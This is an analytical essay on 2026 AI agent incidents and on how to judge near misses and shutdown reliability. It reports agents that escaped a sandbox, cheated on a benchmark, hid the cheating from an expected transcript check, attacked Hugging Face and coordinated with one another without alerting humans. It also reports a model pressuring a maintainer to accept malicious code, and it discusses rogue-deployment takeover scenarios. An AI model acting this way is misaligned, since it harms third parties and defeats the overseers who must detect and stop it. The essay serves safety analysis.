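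The 30-day delay also affected the evidence. Services Australia says the agent wrote files to an internal server, and investigators are still checking this claim. Only the agency could search its own machines for footholds, and it had no reason to do so before 10 September. Many organisations delete detailed network logs after a few weeks or months, so each week of delay can make the search less likely to find a foothold that exists.

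OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Australian officials believe it took no personal information. Both may well be right, because the portal held only non-sensitive data. But officials are still investigating, and three other government bodies may also have been affected. A verdict at this stage would need to include its date and the systems already searched, so readers can tell what later findings might change.

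## How close the incident came to serious harm

In the July incident, the agents copied private code and stole credentials, but they destroyed nothing of importance at Hugging Face, and the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. Some people attribute the limited damage to a margin of safety, and others attribute it to luck. Even a complete record of the incident would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what else could have happened.

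### Why a good outcome misleads

People are bad at judging how close an incident came to serious harm once they know how it turned out. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five studies in which undergraduates rated decisions others had made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician had to decide whether a 55-year-old man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The physician went ahead, and the man lived in one version of the story and died in another.

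In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, students rated a physician's decision more highly when the patient lived than when he died. The students had all the information the physician had, so the death could not have revealed a risk the physician had overlooked. Outcomes affected ratings even among participants who, when asked, said they should not. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues repeated it online in 2023 with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found a larger effect.

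In a 2008 study of near misses, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to rate a manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went perfectly. In another, a design flaw caused a fault, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

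Dillon and Tinsley also tested what people do after a near miss. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Some learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. The researchers later reported in *Harvard Business Review* that about three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups knew the risk was 40%, but the near misses made people more comfortable with it.

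A near miss can also make people too cautious. In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people become more cautious if a near miss reminds them of how close the disaster came. Readers learning about the same weekend may therefore relax too much if they hear that the agents touched only five datasets, or worry too much if they hear that the agents had administrator access.

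### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a method that reduces the influence of the outcome. Since 1979 its accident precursor programme has calculated how close events at reactors came to damaging the core. The event scale described earlier mostly counts the safety layers that remained, whereas this method estimates how likely they were to fail. It has three steps:

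1. Analysts treat whatever failed as failed, with a probability of one.
2. They give every other safeguard its ordinary failure rate, even if it worked on the day. A pump that started when needed might not have, so it gets no extra credit for starting.
3. They calculate the chance that enough of the remaining safeguards would also have failed for the core to suffer severe damage.

If a fault lay hidden for months without setting anything off, the analysts instead calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage during that time. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

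In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered a significant near miss. Leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of an American football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. At the bottom of the cavity, a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, designed to resist corrosion rather than hold pressure, was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

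The lining held and nobody was hurt. The Commission's analysts still concluded that the plant's problems had raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 1,000 over a year, which is six times the threshold for a significant precursor. Their estimate included the cavity, the cracked nozzles and weaknesses in the emergency cooling system, which the plant would have needed if the lining had burst.

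### The figure that people dispute

The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose a company's agents have left their sandbox, so the sandbox's failure gets a probability of one. Three more things must go wrong before the agents do lasting damage. In this invented example, there is a 0.5 chance that the company's monitoring misses the agents, a 0.3 chance that no outsider notices in time, and a 0.02 chance that the agents turn from their task to something that causes lasting damage. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

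| Assumption | Own detection fails | Outside detection fails | Aim turns to lasting damage | Chance of lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| The company's monitoring did fail | 1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| The agents' aim is ten times likelier to turn | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Agents that turn harmful also hide | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

The company can estimate its own detection rate by staging harmless intrusions and counting how many its staff catch. It has no comparable way to measure how often agents' aims will change, because nobody has a long record of similar cases. Two experts could agree on every fact and both detection rates and still differ tenfold in their estimates of the danger, because one puts the probability of such a change at 0.02 and the other at 0.2.

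The bottom row of the table shows that the three figures are not independent, because an agent that meant to do damage might also try to avoid notice. This matters less in a nuclear plant, where a corroded lid can't deliberately hide its condition. In this example, hiding more than triples the risk, even though harmful aims are no more common.

When the method is applied to the July incident, the result depends mostly on the agents' aims. OpenAI's monitoring had failed, so it counts as one. Hugging Face's defenders reacted only after the agents had gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters. That was soon enough to prevent weeks of theft, but probably not a few minutes of deliberate deletion. The main remaining protection against such quick damage was that the agents weren't trying to cause it.

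That protection came partly from OpenAI training its models to avoid harm. But the same training had produced agents that would break into another company to do well on a test, so relying on it as a barrier would be unwise.

### Cotra's estimate and the replies to it

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July incident, thinks it came very close to something much worse. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as writing that, compared with the cheating that AI models were known to do six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The takeover she has in mind would begin with agents gaining control of the AI company itself.

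Her figure describes how far the incident got toward serious harm, not how likely that harm was. An incident can get halfway to serious harm without having a 50% chance of causing it, and in this case nobody knows the full distance. The figure mostly reflects how alarmed she is, so her reasons matter more.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra points to the scale of the incident and the agents' cooperation, ambitious projects and deceptiveness. She says that within four hours of setting up their message board, agents had found and checked a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to hide the cheating from a transcript check that they wrongly expected. Hiding it was also the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face.

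Some agents also put their own tasks at risk to help the others. One with plenty of budget left agreed to an experiment that would end its run but teach the others about the scorer, though it believed it had probably failed already. The agent that had first thought of such experiments backed out of a riskier one when its own run was nearly over. Still, enough agents were willing to help that large projects kept going. Platformer reports that a search of the transcripts found only three to six cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, and none of them alerted one.

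Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds cooperation the most worrying part. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) writes that humans have historically been very bad at this kind of coordination, and he fears AI systems are better at it and much faster.

Cotra thinks one of the main things that limited the danger was that the agents barely thought about humans, whether to warn them or to deceive them. She thinks this limit was probably fragile. The agents got their ideas about the scorer from a research paper on ExploitGym, which described an automated check. If the paper had described people reading the transcripts, she thinks the agents would probably have put similar effort into fooling people. The underlying models can reason about people well enough to give relationship advice, so they could have tried.

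If she is right, agents in July were more likely to have harmful aims, and those aims were more likely to be missed, than the outcome suggests. On 19 July, agents generated so much activity after gaining administrator access that OpenAI's security tools detected it. Quieter agents might have kept that access longer.

She expects that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that run inside an AI company without its knowledge. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as staff handed over more of their work to AI. Her forecast covers only the ability to set up the deployment, and she has not predicted a takeover by then.

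In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. These factors seem related, so the combination may be less rare than OpenAI suggests. A persistent agent with an impossible task has a good reason to look for help, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and spent longer reasoning.

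OpenAI's review of earlier training also makes it harder to call the July incident an "outlier", because the tendencies behind it had been growing for some time, even if the circumstances were unusual. Cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and in one of those runs, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. In another analysis, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

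Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, disagrees with her more about the timing than about the danger. He thinks superintelligence is perhaps five to ten years away and suspects that AI systems will not take over most AI research until the 2030s. Cotra replies that a hidden group of agents could wait, but concedes that a slower pace would give people more chances to find it. This concession is substantial because hidden agents need computing power that somebody pays for, and the longer they wait, the more likely an accountant or a security team is to ask where it is going.

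Platformer also quotes Patel as saying that the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment by agents inside OpenAI, but that he doubts there is one because the consequences would be visible by now. At Hugging Face, according to a report he cites in the interview, agents had built a group of programs across 11 machines that restarted themselves when deleted, so they had at least some of the necessary skill. The lack of visible consequences is good evidence against a noisy deployment but weaker evidence against a quiet one. It is more reassuring that OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster.

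The July incident could have come close to serious harm even if it was predictable. Others reply that it should have surprised no one, because models trained to get high scores will cheat when they can't succeed honestly. If they are right, that is a reason to expect more incidents of the same kind.

The weakest part of Cotra's argument is the step from cheating on a test to controlling a company. As Narayanan and Kapoor stress, the agents were still working on tasks that people had given them. Some of their projects outlived them, since agents from another model found the earlier work on 19 July and took it further, but those agents were apparently trying to cheat too. Cotra argues that agents with almost any ambitious project benefit from more computing power and less supervision, and that a hidden group could drift away from its original purpose. The July agents sought resources that would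 help with many projects at once, which supports the first claim, but there is no comparable evidence yet for the second.

Cotra makes a strong case that the July incident could easily have been quieter and more damaging, but her case that it was halfway to a takeover is much more speculative. She acknowledges that she lacks the expertise and access to fully judge how hard a rogue deployment would be, because that depends on a company's security. Her forecast also assumes that security won't improve dramatically. OpenAI's detection had become much faster by September, although its automatic stop still did not work.

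### What OpenAI's later tests add

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. It compared the simple instructions it uses for research models with its production settings, which include fuller standing instructions and a different harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the production settings.

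OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its report does not give the starting rate, the number of runs or the model tested. The report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another, which might reflect two separate experiments or an error. The phrase "can drop" also suggests that the hundredfold fall may be the best result, not the typical one.

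A hundredfold reduction is still large, and even a tenfold one would be worth having. Its practical effect depends on the starting rate and the number of agents. Cotra says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test in July. If half of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems under the simple instructions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 that would, and in July it took only one agent to find a route and post it for the others.

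OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" system on records of the incident. This system normally has a second model check any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. If the action is risky, the system either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. This is a strict replay test because the records were fixed and only the safeguard was new.

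The result suggests that the warning signs were clear enough for an existing product to spot. But a replay can't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked. If they had given up after the first refusal, the safeguard would have prevented far more than the actions it flagged. But they might have tried something else, as an agent did on 9 July when OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and then the rest of the record would no longer indicate what they would do.

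Catching most dangerous actions is also less reassuring when there are hundreds of agents. Suppose a reviewing model catches 80% of dangerous actions, and an agent must take five of them to reach another company. If the misses are independent, one agent has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting all five through. With 700 agents making one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 20%. The misses probably aren't independent, because a model that misses one kind of action will tend to miss it every time.

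A replay also doesn't show what people would do with the alarm. OpenAI's staff received a good alarm on 27 June and let the run continue. A fair test would also include ordinary, harmless runs, because a reviewer that flags everything would catch every dangerous action, but people would soon ignore it. The same problem affects OpenAI's statement that its public filters against hacking would have flagged the risky ExploitGym runs, since such filters should also flag an agent doing the test as instructed.

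Neither safeguard was in use in July. The tests are good evidence that OpenAI could have made the incident much less likely, and they support using these settings wherever possible. But they don't make the margin in July any larger. The nuclear method would assign a failure probability of one to a safeguard that nobody had switched on.

### How often agents go this far

A single incident is weak evidence of how often agents attempt such things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a rare count of these attempts in its *Incident Report* (2026), which covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In the exercise, seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters and deliberately left internet access open, but it meant the models to attack only the simulation.

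In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

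The overall figure of 8% depends heavily on which models the institute tested most. The figures for each model are uncertain too. If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could be as high as about 15%. Even zero in 44 runs is compatible with a rate of several per cent.

But the runs were not independent. AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Without that agent, the count might have been much lower, so the percentages are a less reliable measure of each model's tendencies. The runs also show how one agent's misbehaviour can make the next agent's easier. OpenAI (2026) reports that this happened with its model, which used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

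The test conditions also limit how far the numbers apply. The prompt listed some systems as off limits but gave no instructions on how the agents could use the internet, and in some runs a mistake led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real. The 8% is therefore a rate for permissive hacking tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

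AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The most serious attempt had already reached people outside the institute by the time anyone noticed. A Mythos 5 agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

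AISI concludes that the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. An analyst using the nuclear method would not treat the maintainer's refusal as certain, and a similar safeguard failed at XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. By early 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the tool's volunteer maintainer, while other apparently invented users pressed him to share control. Jia Tan then put a backdoor into two releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it before it had spread widely, because he wondered why his logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

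## What one successful shutdown says about the next

In July, the UK AI Security Institute's staff ended every run within an hour of noticing the trouble. A stop like this is only a weak sign that the next one will work, and it is weaker still if the next agent is more capable. People who think layered safeguards are working tend to treat it as a sign of future success.

### How many successes it takes

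Let p be the chance that a stop works when somebody needs it. If stops are independent, the chance that n in a row all work is pⁿ. When all n have worked, the 95% lower bound on p is the value at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time, found by solving pⁿ = 0.05.

After one successful shutdown, the 95% lower confidence bound on reliability is only 5%, because a shutdown mechanism that works one time in 20 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on that attempt. Supporting a reliability of 95% at the same confidence level requires 59 successes without a failure.

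| Successes in a row, with no failures | Reliability the record supports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The 5% figure is a lower bound. An off switch that has worked once is probably much more reliable than that, since its engineers' knowledge of how they built it is also evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the switch works 95% of the time or 50% of the time. One success raises her confidence in the 95% figure from 50% to 66%, while one failure cuts it to 9%. She should therefore give much more weight to a failure than to a success.

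One failure also raises the number of trials needed to support 95% reliability from 59 to 93. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, so the table overstates the evidence for its reliability.

It is also easy to count too many trials. If one command stops 700 agents, that is one success, not 700, because a fault in the command would have left all of them running.

### When the next agent is different

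The arithmetic assumes that p is the same every time. By January 1986 the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, a record that supports a reliability of about 88%. NASA then launched Challenger in weather 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch. Rubber seals in a booster rocket failed, and seven people died. The 24 flights were poor evidence of how the seals would behave in that cold.

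A more capable model changes the conditions in a similar way. OpenAI's long-horizon model spent an hour looking for a way past a barrier where earlier models had stopped. Persistence alone can make escape much more likely. Suppose each attempt to leave a sandbox has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A model that stops after one attempt escapes in 0.1% of runs, so a developer could easily see hundreds of runs without an escape. If the next model makes 500 independent attempts per run in the same sandbox, it escapes in 39% of runs.

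Stopping agents can also get harder. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders interrupted the agents by taking one server offline. Two weeks later they also had to remove administrator accounts and deal with files on an outside service, so the first success was a poor guide to the difficulty of the second stop. The all-clear between the two stops was based on three failed requests, which were even weaker evidence.

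OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a better test. Teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that should be out of reach. These trials resemble a real escape much more closely than an ordinary run does, because the models are trying to get out. A developer still needs new trials whenever it trains a stronger model, because the earlier ones couldn't have included it.

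### Safeguards that fail together

Developers can compensate for an unreliable safeguard by adding another. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, both fail together one time in 100. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared fault that disables both, that fault alone makes both fail one time in 100. Separate failures also coincide slightly less than one time in 100, so in total both safeguards fail together about one time in 55.

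The pair now fails almost twice as often, although each safeguard is as good as before. Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal the shared fault, because each would fail one time in ten with or without it. Testing them together would eventually reveal it, but a developer would need 164 joint tests in which the two never both failed to rule out a joint failure rate as high as one in 55. Looking for shared logins, servers and staff is much quicker.

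In June 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama ordered a routine shutdown of one reactor, and 76 of its 185 control rods failed to go in fully. The rods that stuck shared a set of pipes that should have been empty but had filled with water, so they were not the separate safeguards they appeared to be. The operators needed several attempts over about 15 minutes to get all the rods in. Because the shutdown wasn't urgent, they learned about the fault with little harm done.

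### A standard set before the event

An incident produces many figures, and people can usually find one that suits them. After the September incident, someone could truthfully report either that OpenAI's alarm came within 12 minutes or that the run stayed open to the outside for 164 minutes. A developer can prevent this selective reporting by writing down its expectations beforehand.

The usual document for this is a safety case, which has a history in other safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train.

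A useful safety case for containment has to state which safeguard should act, how quickly, and what result would refute the claim. A developer might write that if a model in training contacts an outside address, the network monitor will alert staff within 15 minutes and the automatic stop will end the run within another minute. Missing either limit in even one real breach or unannounced drill refutes the claim, and training then stays paused until staff find the cause. OpenAI's alert in September would have met its limit but the stop would not have, which would have been enough to refute the claim.

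A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, prepared in the years before the crash, had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, when their job was to look for dangers that might not have shown up in that record.

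### What OpenAI has committed to

Eight days after the automatic stop failed, OpenAI set out early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In this training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because it doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

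The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main proposals. Developers would use saved versions of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes and every service the model could reach, which in July would have included the package server. This would test the barriers against nearly the same model they have to contain. Developers would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, which matters because every trial would be misleading if a model behaved well only in tests. A high-priority alert would go to someone on call and automatically pause the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't extend to models that staff or customers are already using.

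In the thezvi post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz isn't sure the proposals would be enough, but thinks fully implementing "the real versions of all of this" would put OpenAI far ahead of where it was.

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job gets an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing output. Once Control Room marks a job as terminated, the model produces nothing more for it. The stop therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code obeying a stop command. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. This is a sensible precaution, because an outage would otherwise leave staff unable to stop anything. OpenAI also requires every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety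 case.

OpenAI has now given three time limits. The first is in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also contains the 30-minute pause rule.

| Step | Limit | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | 30 minutes, as an aim | When monitoring picks up concerning activity |
| Pause the activity, unless staff can establish that the alarm is false | 30 minutes, as an expectation | When staff receive the most serious kind of alert |
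| Block further model output | 35 seconds, as a maximum | When Control Room receives the order to stop |

Together they allow just over an hour, and none of them limits how long a breach can last before monitoring detects it. According to OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face's production credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first compromise on 11 July. Agents didn't run commands on Hugging Face's machines until 11 hours later. A response that took an hour from the first compromise could have prevented those commands, but the credentials would already have been on the message board.

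The 35 seconds are also the least important part of the delay. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong in September, which earlier press accounts had left out. The run did not stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff apparently spent much of the two and a half hours undecided about whether to stop the run, and a faster switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to use it.

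OpenAI said in August that it was building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people on call don't respond. That might not have helped in September either, because someone did respond, within three minutes. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This change is more promising because it removes the human decision from the kind of case that went wrong.

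These limits bind only OpenAI. Developers have no consistent approach to escalation, so one company's promise is hard to compare with another's. That could change if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic form a joint standards body, which thezvi reports they plan to do by early 2027. A good first task for it would be to agree on when each clock starts.

The commitments have had few real tests. Alerting has the best record. It worked in September, and when OpenAI replayed the July records, the new monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The 30-minute pause rule appears to have failed in September, about a month after OpenAI announced it. Control Room came later, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that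 OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results for it or said how often it has stopped a job.

### What a drill can establish

A developer can collect trials by staging incidents instead of waiting for real ones, but it can only rehearse routes that someone has thought of. A drill written at OpenAI in April, for example, would probably not have included agents leaving one another notes on a package server.

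This is a good objection to using drills as evidence about prevention, and partly about detection, since a monitor may catch a staged breach and miss an unfamiliar one. But the steps after an alarm are much the same whatever route the agent took. Someone has to receive the alarm, decide to act on it, have the authority to stop the run and confirm that everything has ended. OpenAI's failures on 27 June and 20 September both came after the alarm, and drills could have exposed either weakness.

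A realistic drill might start at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, with no warning to the people on call. A tester would run a harmless program that contacts a decoy address outside the sandbox, then record when the alert arrived, how long the responder took to decide, and whether that person felt free to halt an expensive run without waking a manager. OpenAI promised in August to clarify who may pause or end activity and who may approve restarting it, and a drill would show whether staff believe the written policy. The tester could also start a few extra copies of the program without telling anyone. If staff declared the incident over while one was still running, they would have repeated the oversight of late July, when a forgotten checkpoint stayed in use.

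Drills can also uncover faults that nobody had anticipated, as the routine shutdown at Browns Ferry did. They are less useful against an agent that attacks the shutdown mechanism, unless the tester lets a capable model try this under close guard.

The mechanical steps are easy to repeat. Control Room handles every job in the same way, so OpenAI could test it by starting and stopping 299 harmless jobs. If all of them stopped within 35 seconds, OpenAI could claim 99% reliability for that step under those conditions. CIOL points out that a job's other programs may keep running after the model has stopped producing output, so the test should also check that those programs have stopped.

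Testing people takes longer. At one drill a week, a company would need nearly 14 months to collect 59 successes, and by then it would probably have new models and new staff. Four drills a year seem more practical. Four successes would support a claim of only 47% reliability for the human steps, but a failure would reveal a problem the company could fix before the next real alarm.
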